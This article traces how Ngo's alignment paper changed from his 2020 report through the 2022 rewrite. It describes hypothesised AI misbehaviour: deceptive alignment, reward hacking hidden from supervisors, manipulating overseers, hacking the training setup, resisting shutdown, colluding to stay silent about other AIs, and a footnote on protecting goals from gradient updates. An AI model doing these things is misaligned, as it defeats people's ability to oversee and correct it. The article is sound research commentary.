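# How "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" was written and revised, 2022 to 2024

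## What is the paper, and what did it take from Ngo's 2020 report?

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) is a paper by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI. Its central claim is that AI systems trained with today's methods could learn goals that conflict with human interests, and could behave well in training while hiding those goals. Ngo wrote the first version alone, and in it he called misaligned goals likely unless people take substantial action to prevent them. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined him for a major rewrite in December 2022, and ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the paper in 2024.

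"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" changed a good deal between versions, though people tend to cite it as a single work. The first version is a first-person essay. In December 2022 the three authors called one behaviour "deceptive reward hacking", which they later renamed "situationally-aware reward hacking", so a quotation can be accurate for one version and wrong for another. Ngo had already worked out much of the argument in a September 2020 report. The paper reuses that report and is also an attempt to repair it.

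### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Ngo's examples were running a company, writing a software program and formulating a new scientific theory. He excluded physical work but included giving instructions about it. He admitted the definition is loose and compared it with "energy" in 17th-century physics, a concept that started vague and became clearer over time.

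The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Competence is not enough, because a system may understand its instructions perfectly and still pursue something else.

Deep learning, the method behind current AI, trains a neural network by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes the network's behaviour down as rules. A policy is the trained network viewed as something that chooses actions. Ngo preferred "policy" to "agent" because his claims concern how the network chooses actions even when it no longer receives rewards, for instance after release.

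In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward. The network acts, a reward function assigns a number to the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game by hand, but writing one for helpful answers is much harder. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge samples of the model's outputs and the developers train the model on rewards learned from those judgements.

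Most of the argument in both Ngo's 2020 report and the 2022 paper concerns the difference between a policy's goals and its reward function. Reward shapes the weights during training, but the policy's eventual goals depend on what it has come to represent internally.

### The versions

Ngo posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 11 August 2022, and later that month on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers, often before peer review. arXiv numbers each version of a paper and keeps the older ones available, so anyone can still compare v1 with v8.

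| Date | Version | Authors | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2022 | Forum post | Ngo | Effective Altruism Forum |
| 30 August 2022 | v1 | Ngo | First arXiv version |
| 14 December 2022 | v2 | Ngo, Chan, Mindermann | Major rewrite |
| 16 December 2022 | v3 | Ngo, Chan, Mindermann | Replacement two days later |
| 22 February 2023 | v4 | Ngo, Chan, Mindermann | Revision |
| 1 September 2023 | v5 | Ngo, Chan, Mindermann | Revision |
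| 19 March 2024 | v6 | Ngo, Chan, Mindermann | Revision in the conference year |
| 2024 | Proceedings text | Ngo, Chan, Mindermann | ICLR version, different from the arXiv texts |
| 3 March 2025 | v7 | Ngo, Chan, Mindermann | Revision after the conference |
| 4 May 2025 | v8 | Ngo, Chan, Mindermann | Eighth arXiv version |

### The 2020 report and its four premises

The earlier report, *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), came out on 28 September 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety. In about 15,000 words, Ngo argued that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. He was dissatisfied with the existing arguments because early work had become less relevant to modern machine learning and recent work was, he wrote, "scattered and brief". He had meant only to summarise other people's arguments but ended up writing mostly his own.

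He called the core of it the "second species" argument. Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at those things and do not want to obey, humanity drops to second place. In *AGI safety from first principles* Ngo broke this into four premises, and claimed a significant chance that all of them would hold without a concerted effort at prevention:

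1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo's argument about superintelligence began with how people learn. Almost everything people learn through evolution and childhood concerns tasks other than their adult jobs, which they manage by reusing general skills. An AI could in principle train on each task separately, but there is too little data for tasks like running a company, so Ngo expected the important systems to acquire general skills as well. Once one system reaches human level, people can copy it easily. The copies can learn from each other, as humans do through culture, and help design their successors. He pictured an AI improving itself by changing its architecture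 or training regime and then training again, rather than by editing its own weights, which he likened to making a person cleverer by brain surgery.

The premise about agency needed more argument. The usual reason to expect a capable AI to seek power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo accepted the thesis but argued that it makes an agent dangerous only if the agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from those intermediate goals, and if the agent follows the reasoning through to extreme outcomes. He did not think it was clear that AGIs would meet these conditions. He argued that humans are weaker evidence for the concern than they seem, because evolution gave people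 a direct drive for power, and our species took over the planet through many individuals each making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further, without anyone planning across centuries.

Ngo also distinguished an agent's design objective, meaning what its makers selected it to do well at, from the agent's own goals. Insects sustain complex societies without understanding them. The AI systems AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had learned to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 at a very high level, and Ngo thought they probably didn't understand what they were doing either.

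What, then, does it take for a system to have a goal of its own? Ngo considered three existing answers and found each of them wanting. Under expected utility theory, practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the theory rules almost nothing out. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" predicts a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires, which works only for someone who already knows roughly what it is after. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had defined an optimizer as a system that searches for options scoring well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Ngo thought that promising, but he wondered what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. His own proposal was a set of six traits, each a matter of degree:

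- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: effects over large distances and long times make a difference to its choices.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the single plan it judges best.
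- Flexibility: it adapts the plan as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. A very advanced language model might have a detailed picture of the world that leaves out the model itself.

Ngo argued that agency does not simply emerge from high intelligence and that training has to select for it. He cited Moravec's paradox, which says that the skills humans find most complex are often the easiest for machines, and the reverse. An AI that does science may therefore be easier to build than one with desires. But he also gave reasons why training might select for agency. In an open-ended environment, agents that think over long time horizons do better, so training there favours planning, and competition between agents would probably strengthen this effect. Developers would also have a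 commercial motive to build more agentic systems because they are more useful. He did not settle the question, writing that it was "very uncertain which training regimes will work best to produce AGIs".

Training tasks are small in scale, so Ngo argued that an agent could acquire large-scale goals by generalising from smaller ones. Evolution never significantly favoured people who cared about the other side of the world or the next several centuries, yet some people now devote their lives to such things. Ngo suggested that an agent frames its goals in the concepts it has, so its goals broaden as it extends those concepts to new circumstances. An agent that was always rewarded for accumulating resources in training might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible.

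In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo asked readers to treat the objective function, the formula that training optimises, as a tool for shaping an agent's motivations and cognition rather than as a specification of what the designers want. Other writers had divided the alignment problem into outer alignment, whether the objective rewards the right things, and inner alignment, whether the trained system adopts that objective as its own. Ngo preferred to consider the training process as a whole. His main worry was an AGI that understands what people want but does not care, because it acquired other motivations in training. This could happen because supervisors cannot always recognise good behaviour, and because seeking influence may help an agent do well in training and so be reinforced. It is also hard to construct training examples on which the intended goal and a similar one lead to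 different actions. He thought inner misalignment would depend on whether instrumentally useful subgoals arise in training, and on how complex they are compared with the intended objective. He was presumably worried that a network would learn something like "get more resources" more readily than a complicated human preference.

Whether a misaligned AGI would take control depends on how fast AI improves around human level, how well people can see what their systems are doing, how tightly they constrain the systems they deploy, and whether they coordinate. Ngo's plan was to aim for AGIs that try to do what their operators want and surpass humans at safety and governance research. Until such AGIs existed, people could coordinate to deploy only transparent systems, in constrained ways.

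### Objections, and Ngo's later view

One reader challenged the claim that only large-scale goals lead to power-seeking with two standard thought experiments about modest-sounding goals. In one, an AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing hardware. In the other, an AI that manages a paperclip factory converts the Earth into paperclips. Ngo replied that these examples leave out what it means to give an AI a goal. An AI rewarded for every maths problem it solves, in a setting where it can only think, may have learned to solve problems by any means possible or to solve them by thinking, and both thought experiments rely on the first possibility.

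The reader objected that humans had launched rockets without being trained to. Ngo replied that someone who wants a cup of coffee could order ten to be surer that at least one arrives. Most people don't, often because they never thought of the goal as maximising the probability of getting coffee. He conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad word, since it describes how an agent thinks about a goal as well as the goal itself. He was also "pretty uncertain" which kind of goal training would produce by default.

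This is a good reply to the paperclip story, but it weakens the report's premise about agency. That premise depends on goals growing from small training tasks to worldwide ambitions, which is only a possibility if goals can stay within their original context. By August 2022 Ngo had taken a firmer position and saw little reason to think that an AGI's goals would remain small in scale as it became more capable.

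Another reader objected that the six traits bring back the represented objective that Ngo had criticised in Hubinger's definition, and only make it harder to notice. The reader argued that choosing plans by the value of their outcomes requires some internal standard of value. Ngo partly agreed. He said that his version relied on the system representing the values of its choices, and that he did not know how much of an improvement this was. He still kept the idea in the 2022 paper, which defines a policy's goals as the outcomes that the policy robustly represents as having high value.

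A longer commentary criticised the hope of building less agentic AI first and using it to help align the rest. The commentator argued that a highly capable system without goals may not stay harmless, because someone can connect it to a weaker system that has goals. For example, a mediocre stock-trading AI could consult a superintelligent question-answering system on how to maximise profit. Ngo's six traits can describe the combination, since he allowed that a group of systems may be an agent even if no member is. But the objection implies that the degree of agency in any one model is a poor guide to safety.

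Ngo discussed the report again in March 2022 in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. Filan asked him for the strongest criticisms of the case for AGI risk. Ngo said that few explanations of the alignment problem were short, accessible, compelling and aimed at people competent in machine learning. He said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did not engage with machine learning and that Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* spent little time on why to expect the risks. He had written the 2020 report to fill that gap and thought that a small part of it remained.

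He also told Filan that he was moving away from a clean distinction between outer and inner alignment. He expected real systems to fall somewhere between the extremes of a policy guided by a reward function alone and one that has trained on a reward function but no longer refers to it. In the August paper, the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" appear only in a footnote. The main text instead uses "reward misspecification" for a mismatch between what the reward function scores highly and what its designers want, and "goal misgeneralization" for the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in situations unlike those of training.

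In the same conversation he warned against reasoning only from the highest-scoring behaviour that a reward function permits. In some stylised sense, dog breeding would reward a dog that took over the world, but it has not pushed dogs' motivations in that direction, and he hoped the same might hold for AI systems more intelligent than humans. Whether it holds depends on the details of training, which the 2020 report does not specify. Ngo meant the report to cover AIs built with very different models, algorithms and training regimes, and he declined to reason from particular architectures because researchers knew too little about how cognition maps onto them.

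For a machine-learning researcher, that generality is a drawback. The account of agency in *AGI safety from first principles* does not specify what data the system sees, who assigns its rewards or when in training a goal would appear, and it gives no way to measure the six traits. Ngo supports it largely with human evolution and everyday comparisons. He uses AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as examples but cites no experiment to look for goals inside either system. In August 2022 he counted the report among earlier presentations that had mainly framed the arguments as "abstract principles", and he built the new paper around one illustrative training process, which he followed through three phases.

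## What did Ngo's own version of August 2022 argue?

Ngo's training story turns the broad premises of 2020 into predictions about one imagined system. He credited the approach to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), a report that the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra had published the month before. In Cotra's report, an imaginary company called Magma trains a model named Alex to do a scientist's computer work. Alex learns first to predict what it will see next, then to imitate people, and finally to earn rewards on many different tasks, many of which human judges score.

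Cotra assumed that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training keeps working as models and tasks grow, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She thought that if all three assumptions hold, misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over. She adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort, not because she believed them.

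Ngo kept the idea of following one system through training but left out the company. His system is a single neural network with several output heads. One head learns to predict the next observation from large amounts of data, such as text and images. Another chooses actions, and developers train it by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks that it performs through ordinary language and computer interfaces. Its rewards come from human feedback and automated evaluations. Training continues until the policy this head has learned matches or exceeds human performance on most of the tasks, at which point Ngo counts it as an AGI.

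Ngo divided his story into three phases according to what the policy can do, whereas Cotra divided hers into a laboratory stage and a deployment stage. In phase 1 the policy learns to plan, in phase 2 it comes to understand its own training, and in phase 3 it outgrows human supervision. Ngo added that the phases have no sharp boundaries.

The forum post of 11 August and v1 of 30 August make the same argument, but Ngo softened some of the wording in v1. In the forum post, he expected this training process "as well as a wide range of possible alternatives" to plausibly produce AGIs with disastrous goals. In v1, he claimed this only for similar processes and warned that any such outline would have many omissions and inaccuracies. He also removed a remark that AGIs would process signals far faster than brains. A reader had pointed out that language models take about 50 milliseconds to produce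 each token (a word or piece of a word), which is roughly human speed. Ngo agreed that the remark was probably misleading and wrote about improvements in algorithms instead.

### Phase 1: learning to plan

Phase 1 starts with representations, the patterns inside a network that stand for features of its task. Ngo cited experiments on these. Chris Olah and colleagues had produced images of what parts of an image-recognition network respond to, including wheels and dog heads. Max Jaderberg and colleagues had studied a policy that plays Capture the Flag and found a neuron that activates when an opponent takes the policy's flag.

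Ngo distinguished two ways a policy can use representations. It follows heuristics if it goes straight from a situation to an action, and pursues goals if it represents the possible outcomes of different actions and chooses by how much it values them. He thought that most existing policies mainly follow heuristics, but he expected this to change as policies act coherently over longer periods. He found it hard to imagine policies carrying out sophisticated real-world strategies without in some sense "knowing what they're aiming for". AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go system, plans using a search that programmers wrote into its code, but Arthur Guez and colleagues had found some evidence that networks can learn to plan when trained only to output actions.

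Ngo was still unsure about existing systems when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He said that systems that play Dota or StarCraft may have learned only a mass of heuristics, such as going left when the enemy approaches the base. He also gave a shorter version of his case, arguing that AI systems are becoming general enough to do tasks that are new to them, and will plausibly do this by reasoning about which actions lead to which outcomes. The more powerful that reasoning is, he argued, the more exactly the outcomes need to be what people want.

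The goals a policy learns depend partly on its rewards, and developers often get rewards wrong. In an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a policy learned to place a claw between the camera and a ball, and human judges rewarded it because the claw seemed to be grasping the ball. Ngo expected the same kind of error to do more harm in more capable systems. A policy that learns to value profitable trades might manipulate the market, and one that learns to value compelling results might falsify data.

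Those goals belong to particular tasks. Ngo was more concerned with goals that earn reward across many tasks, and he gave an early example for each of three kinds:

- **Aligned goals**, such as obedience and honesty, which developers deliberately reward. InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained with human feedback, follows instructions much more consistently than the original.
- **Goals tied to supervision**, such as producing answers that sound plausible, whether or not they are true. Language models invent convincing false answers when they do not know the right one, even after training for honesty.
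- **Goals that are useful almost everywhere**, such as curiosity or making money. DeepMind's XLand policies learned to experiment, to use simple tools and to switch to easier targets.

These examples show behaviour, and inferring a goal from it takes a further step. A model can give plausible falsehoods without valuing plausibility. The XLand example is the most awkward, because Ngo describes what those policies learned as heuristics, which by his own definition are the alternative to goals. He admitted that the definitions were imprecise but hoped they would guide experiments. When a reviewer later judged the text worse than the 2020 report, Ngo replied that he thought it was better because it came closer to concepts people might investigate directly.

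Ngo expected aligned goals to drive most of a policy's behaviour throughout phase 1. The policy would not yet be capable of complex deception, so people would gradually notice and penalise its misbehaviour.

### Phase 2: situational awareness and deception

Situational awareness is a policy's ability to identify and use knowledge about itself, its training and its context when it chooses actions. Ngo took the term from Cotra, who described it as a spectrum. A computer-controlled character in a video game shows no sign of knowing that anything exists outside the game. GPT-3 can state that it is a language model from OpenAI, but it cannot consistently predict text that describes its own architecture and training data. Most dogs seem to understand that they are less likely to get into trouble for stealing food when nobody is looking. Schoolchildren make subtler inferences about their teachers,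 and Cotra expected Alex to end up well past them on this spectrum.

Ngo expected training to produce situational awareness because it helps a policy earn reward. A policy that knows its own abilities will not propose plans it cannot carry out, and one that knows how machine-learning systems commonly fail can better judge whether its answer is right. But the same skill would let a policy recognize that other facts are relevant, such as how its supervisor will score an episode and which tests developers use to check alignment.

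At this point, training starts to reinforce the three kinds of goal differently. Aligned goals still earn high reward most of the time, but wherever the reward function is misspecified, an honest policy passes up the highest-scoring action. A policy that aims at the reward itself always takes that action, so Ngo expected training to reinforce this goal more consistently than any other. Again following Cotra, he called pursuing it "playing the training game".

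Goals that are useful everywhere can lead to the same behaviour indirectly. Suppose a policy has the goal of making money over a period longer than one training episode. It may reason that if it behaves well now, people will later deploy another copy of it that pursues the same goal, and that high reward will prevent training from changing its goals. This is deceptive alignment, in which a policy behaves well in training mainly because doing so serves some other goal later.

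In a footnote, Ngo sketched how a policy might protect its goals when trained with an algorithm called advantage actor-critic. The algorithm adjusts the policy in proportion to the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected total reward from the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. If the policy picks actions for which Q(s, a) ≈ V(s), the algorithm barely adjusts it. The policy would therefore protect its goals by choosing actions about as good as its usual ones, which is a somewhat different aim from earning as much reward as possible.

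Ngo weakened the main claim of phase 2 between the two August texts. In the forum post, he predicted that policies would deceptively pursue misaligned goals that correlate strongly with higher reward. In v1, he predicted only that they would do so "while still getting high training reward". That could be true even if honest and deceptive policies scored equally well, in which case training wouldn't favor either. But v1 also predicts that policies will come to value honesty less over time. That requires deception to score higher, which Ngo still thought likely.

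A policy earns a higher score by deceiving only where the rewards are flawed. One reader asked whether phase 2 would go wrong if phase 1 had gone perfectly, reasoning that a policy with the right goals when it became situationally aware would have no reason to turn deceptive. Ngo replied that perfect goals are very unlikely at that stage, because the world is so big and there is so much the policy won't know. His reply leaves open how a policy with nearly right goals would behave, which seems the more realistic case.

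Another reader suggested that developers might skip phase 1 by starting with a model that is already situationally aware and fine-tuning it for a task. If the task were to maximise nominal GDP, the model would know from the start that printing money works best, and that people would modify it if it did so in training, so it would wait until deployment to do it. The model would never go through the phase in which Ngo expected aligned goals to take hold.

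Ngo thought deception would become increasingly hard to catch. A misaligned policy could follow instructions most of the time and disobey them where nobody is likely to notice. More capable policies might manipulate their supervisors emotionally, hide money for later, or hack the computers they run on to change their own training. If developers see less deception as training goes on, they cannot tell whether the policy has become more obedient or more careful about hiding its deception. They could set traps, but a policy can usually recognise an artificial situation more easily than developers can construct one. The main remedy Ngo knew of was to have other AIs help people judge a policy's behaviour.

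Ngo's evidence for deception came from questions he put to GPT-3. The model could describe ways for an AI to manipulate its supervisors. When a prompt described a reviewer as a conspiracy theorist, GPT-3 chose the answer that people never landed on the Moon. Ngo did not claim that GPT-3 was situationally aware, and he noted that its answers became incoherent when he probed for details. The answers are evidence that a model can talk about deceiving people, but they don't show that a model would deceive people to protect a goal.

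### Phase 3: goals that outgrow supervision

In phase 3 the policy clearly surpasses human intelligence. Ngo expected AGIs to work too fast for people to monitor and to do kinds of science that people struggle to understand. People might use some AGIs to watch others, but the AGIs could collude by staying silent about each other's misbehaviour. One reader, who agreed with the general case, thought sceptical researchers would easily dismiss this point because nearly all the argument for it was in a footnote, where it remains in v1.

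If supervision no longer works, an AGI's behaviour on new tasks depends on how it generalises the goals it already has. Ngo expected those goals to expand to larger scales, meaning that AGIs would use more resources to achieve them more fully and with higher probability, in bigger environments and over longer periods. As in 2020, he argued that goals broaden along with the concepts that frame them. The goal "understand the world", for example, has no built-in limit of place or time. He did not expect an AGI to settle on a bounded goal, such as having novel experiences but not too many of them.

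Ngo next turned to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which he had already used in 2020. Because gaining power helps achieve almost any large-scale goal, Ngo thought it likely that superhuman AGIs would find strategies that disempower humans, even though he could not predict their goals. He worried most about technological power, because technology had let a handful of countries dominate the world.

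The evidence is thinnest in phase 3. Ngo relies on theoretical work, including a formal treatment of power-seeking by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and again on a comparison with human evolution. He predicts an inductive bias, a tendency that makes a training method favour one generalisation over another, although he concedes that such biases are hard to predict. His overview cites research by Lauro Langosco and colleagues on goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning, but he does not use it to argue for phase 3.

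One reader disagreed mainly with where the story placed goal misgeneralization. Weak versions of it were already happening in small experiments and commercial systems, so researchers could study it immediately, but they probably could not yet study high levels of situational awareness. The December rewrite changed the order.

### Would aligned goals generalise too?

Ngo raised the objection that if an AGI extends its other goals to larger scales, it might extend obedience or concern for human wellbeing in the same way. He answered it separately for constraints, such as obedience and honesty, and for positive goals, such as human wellbeing.

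Ngo argued that a more intelligent AGI will find more ways around constraints. An AGI trained to obey people could later manipulate them into giving only the instructions that help it gain power. Ngo compared this to an adult persuading a child to eat something poisonous. The AGI would understand that people do not want to be manipulated. But "obey humans in a non-manipulative way" is only one way to extend "obey humans", and Ngo argued that almost all the others allow some form of manipulation.

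Positive goals have a different problem, which is that an AGI not bound by obedience has no reason to let people correct its goals. Developers would therefore have to give it, from the start, goals that still produce good results in very unfamiliar circumstances. Ngo thought this very difficult, especially because humans disagree about which positive goals to aim for.

One reader observed that the argument about positive goals is mostly a reason why developers must get them right on the first attempt, and does not show that they generalise badly. This seems correct, and it means that Ngo's answer depends heavily on constraints failing, because people could keep correcting an AGI that remained obedient.

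The argument about constraints also has a gap. Most conceivable extensions of obedience may permit some manipulation, but training does not select among them at random, and Ngo does not explain which ones it would tend to produce. A network that already has a clear concept of manipulation might learn the intended rule quite easily.

Ngo's argument about how exactly goals have to generalise is stronger. Many different versions of "make money" lead to power-seeking, while a slightly wrong version of honesty may leave a loophole for a very capable planner to find. Aligned goals could therefore generalise just as well as other goals and still fail. v1 has no experimental evidence on how often such loopholes would be serious.

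### Ngo's advice

Ngo presented much of the August text as his own expectations. He thought few people would agree with all of his claims, and he encouraged readers to write critiques. In a footnote, he added that the more implausible the claims seemed, the more surprising and concerning it was that nobody had published a comprehensive rebuttal.

Ngo recommended a line of research for each phase. For phase 1, researchers should automate the supervision of tasks that people can already judge, for example by training AIs to evaluate each other. For phase 2, they should extend supervision to tasks that people cannot judge unaided. For phase 3, he wanted interpretability methods (ways of working out what a network is computing) good enough to understand and modify an AGI's thinking. Researchers might use them to make a policy falsely believe that it could misbehave without being caught. One reader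 thought interpretability would help more in phase 2, before a deceptive policy learned to get around it. Ngo replied that other methods could help in phase 2, while interpretability seemed to be the only thing that would really help in phase 3.

Ngo prioritized the problems in the later phases because he expected ordinary progress in machine learning to solve more of the early problems than of the later ones. He thought the most valuable research would be detailed reasoning about how alignment methods scale up to AGI, and he gave less priority to fixing early versions of the problems in existing systems.

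A reader disagreed on both points. The reader argued that companies might never build even a good method of supervision if the engineering was hard enough. Researchers had published on reinforcement learning from human preferences in 2017, yet few leading AI systems used it in 2022. The reader also expected more from close work on current systems. This second objection has some force because the text was meant for machine-learning researchers, most of whom work by experiment.

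Ngo was pessimistic about governance. He thought regulation would work only if all the relevant laboratories in all the relevant countries accepted meaningful restrictions, and if governments reacted much faster than they had to COVID. A law that stopped AGIs from owning property might achieve little, because an AGI could find people to own things on its behalf. He knew of no proposed measure that could plausibly prevent the deployment of misaligned AGIs under these conditions.

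He sounded more hopeful in the interview with 80,000 Hours. His team at OpenAI was studying what outsiders could verify about large models and the chips that run them, and he saw some reasons for optimism about regulating the largest training runs. The world had muddled through with nuclear weapons better than many people expected in the 1960s and 1970s, and he thought it might do so again. But he expected advances in algorithms and computing to make a model of any given capability easier to build.

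## What changed when Chan and Mindermann joined in December 2022?

Lawrence Chan, then at UC Berkeley, and Sören Mindermann, then at Oxford, joined Ngo as co-authors in v2 on 14 December 2022, and v3 replaced it two days later. On 10 January 2023 the three announced the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, with "major rewrite" in the post's title.

The label is accurate. The August text followed one policy through three phases of training. In v3, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann instead describe three properties that could emerge when developers use reinforcement learning to train an AGI:

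- **Deceptive reward hacking:** the policy exploits flawed rewards only where it predicts that its supervisors won't notice.
- **Internally-represented goals:** the policy learns goals that carry over to situations unlike those of training.
- **Power-seeking behaviour:** the policy pursues those goals by means such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

The paper still describes an imagined training process, but most of the detail is now in an endnote. The network now has a critic, an extra output head that helps train the head that chooses actions. Training now ends when the policy is superhuman at most of its tasks, whereas in the August version it could end when the policy matched people.

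### Where the phases went

The three properties do not correspond one to one with the three phases.

| August 2022 | Place in v3 |
|---|---|
| Phase 1: flawed rewards | Deceptive reward hacking |
| Phase 1: learning to plan and acquiring goals | Internally-represented goals |
| Phase 2: situational awareness and hidden misbehaviour | Deceptive reward hacking |
| Phase 2: deceptive alignment | Power-seeking behaviour |
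| Phase 3: goals growing to larger scales | Internally-represented goals |
| Phase 3: collusion and gaining control | Power-seeking behaviour |

The most important move was to place deceptive alignment after the argument for long-term goals. A policy has a reason to behave well now for the sake of something later only if its goals extend beyond the current training episode. In August, Ngo relied on such goals in phase 2 and promised a fuller argument for them in phase 3. The three authors give that argument first, then ask what a policy with long-term goals would do during training. They answer, as Ngo had, that it would try to earn high reward to win people's trust and protect its goals. Influencing other agents and preserving one's own goals are both common instrumental subgoals, so the revision treats deceptive alignment as one form of power-seeking.

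The move also separates two kinds of deception that phase 2 had treated together. In deceptive reward hacking, a policy scores higher by misbehaving during training. A deceptively aligned policy may behave well throughout training and misbehave only once good behaviour stops being useful. The authors think a policy can learn a misaligned goal even from correct rewards, so better rewards might not prevent deceptive alignment, though they would reduce reward hacking.

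The new order creates its own difficulty. The authors expect long-term, large-scale goals partly because policies with such goals would consistently earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals. They support this with the account of deceptive alignment, which assumes that the policy already has such goals. The argument isn't circular if the goals first arise in some other way, but it can only explain why they would last, so separate evidence is needed that they would arise at all.

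In August, one reader commenting on *what misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, the Alignment Forum copy of that month's text, picked out two sections of phase 3 as the least well argued: the one on goals growing to large scales and the one on such goals leading to power-seeking. v3 also moves part of the case for collusion between AIs from a footnote into the main text. Developers might hope to prevent collusion by making rewards zero-sum, so that one AI gains only when another loses. The authors reply that deceptively aligned policies would choose actions for their long-term consequences and could therefore give up reward now. They support the claim that collusion is feasible mainly by pointing out that humans often collude.

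### Flawed rewards and misgeneralized goals

In his August overview, Ngo named reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization but didn't give readers a way to tell them apart in practice. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann define both, and use "reward hacking" for gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward function. They also distinguish goal misgeneralization, where a policy that behaved well in training acts competently but undesirably on a new task, from capability misgeneralization, where it performs the new task badly.

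Their main example of goal misgeneralization is an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded a policy for collecting keys and using them to open boxes. In training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up another key was always useful. When the researchers tested the policy with more keys than boxes, it skilfully went on collecting keys, although most were now useless.

These definitions suggest that a developer can diagnose a policy's misbehaviour by asking how the reward function would score it. In the claw experiment, the human judges gave high scores to a claw that only seemed to hold the ball, so the fault lay in the rewards. In the keys experiment, the rewards were for keys that opened boxes, but the policy had learned to pursue something that only correlated with this in training. A developer would correct the judging in the first experiment and vary the number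 of keys in the second.

The test is harder to apply to a language model. InstructGPT competently answered some questions that its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Rohin Shah and colleagues speculated that this was goal misgeneralization. But it would be reward hacking if the people rating its answers had sometimes rewarded such help, and one would have to check the ratings to know.

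### What counts as having a goal

In August, a policy's goals were the outcomes it robustly represents as having high value. v3 replaces this with three conditions, all of which a policy must meet:

1. It represents outcomes, meaning high-level features of its environment that its behaviour could influence.
2. It represents predictions about what each plan would bring about.
3. It consistently relies on both when it acts, picking whatever it expects to produce certain favoured outcomes. Those favoured outcomes are its goals.

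Researchers can look for evidence of each condition. They can search a network for patterns that track an outcome, such as the capture of a flag, and check whether the network predicts what a plan would bring about. For the third condition, they could alter the network's representation of an outcome and see whether its choices change to match. Under the August definition, they also had to find a representation of value. Under v3 they don't, because a policy can favour an outcome simply by reliably choosing what leads to it. This partly answers the reader who objected in 2020 that Ngo's account of agency relied on some hidden internal standard of value.

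The definition's weak point is the word "consistently", because the authors admit that nobody has a formal definition of consistent behaviour across different tasks, except in a few special cases. A policy that goes for keys in one small maze might meet the third condition or might just have a habit of moving towards keys, and the definition does not specify how many situations would be enough to tell which. The authors also leave open whether networks trained only to predict text could have goals in this sense, for instance by learning to imitate people who have them.

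v3 has a new account of where misaligned goals come from, too. A goal is aligned to the extent that it matches widespread human preferences about how AI should behave, and misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with such goals. The authors expect policies to learn whichever goals are most consistently correlated with reward, and they give two reasons why some of these would be misaligned. If rewards are wrong in the same way across many tasks, they reinforce a goal that fits the error. If supervisors often overestimate a policy's performance, for example, it may learn to make people believe it has behaved well. Correct rewards can also go along with something else. Many real tasks require resources, so a policy may learn to acquire resources for their own sake.

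The August version used curiosity as an example of a goal that is useful almost everywhere. v3 moves it to the examples of flawed rewards, because some developers directly reward a policy for finding novel states, and the policy may keep seeking novelty when people don't want it to.

### Broad and narrow goals

In v3, a goal is broadly-scoped if it extends over long periods, operates at a large scale, covers many kinds of task or still applies in unprecedented situations. Any other goal is narrowly-scoped. In August, Ngo had written about goals expanding to "larger scales". The new definition is easier to test, since researchers can train a policy on short or simple tasks and see what it pursues on longer or unfamiliar ones.

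The definition is also looser, because a goal needs only one of the four features to count as broad. A system that tries to translate accurately from any language has a goal that covers many tasks, but it would gain nothing from controlling more resources next year. The argument for power-seeking depends on goals that extend over time or scale. Evidence that a policy applies its goal to many kinds of task therefore supports the claim that the goal is broad, but gives little support to the claim that the policy will seek power.

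The authors use InstructGPT as an example. Developers trained it to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French as well. The authors suggest that it had learned a representation of obedience that works across languages. This is evidence that what a model learns can extend beyond the cases it trained on, but not that it extends to tasks that take longer or need more resources, since following an instruction in French requires neither. An optimist could also cite this result, because the goal that generalised was obedience, one of the aligned goals that Ngo had expected to generalise badly.

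### Three examples that changed their meaning

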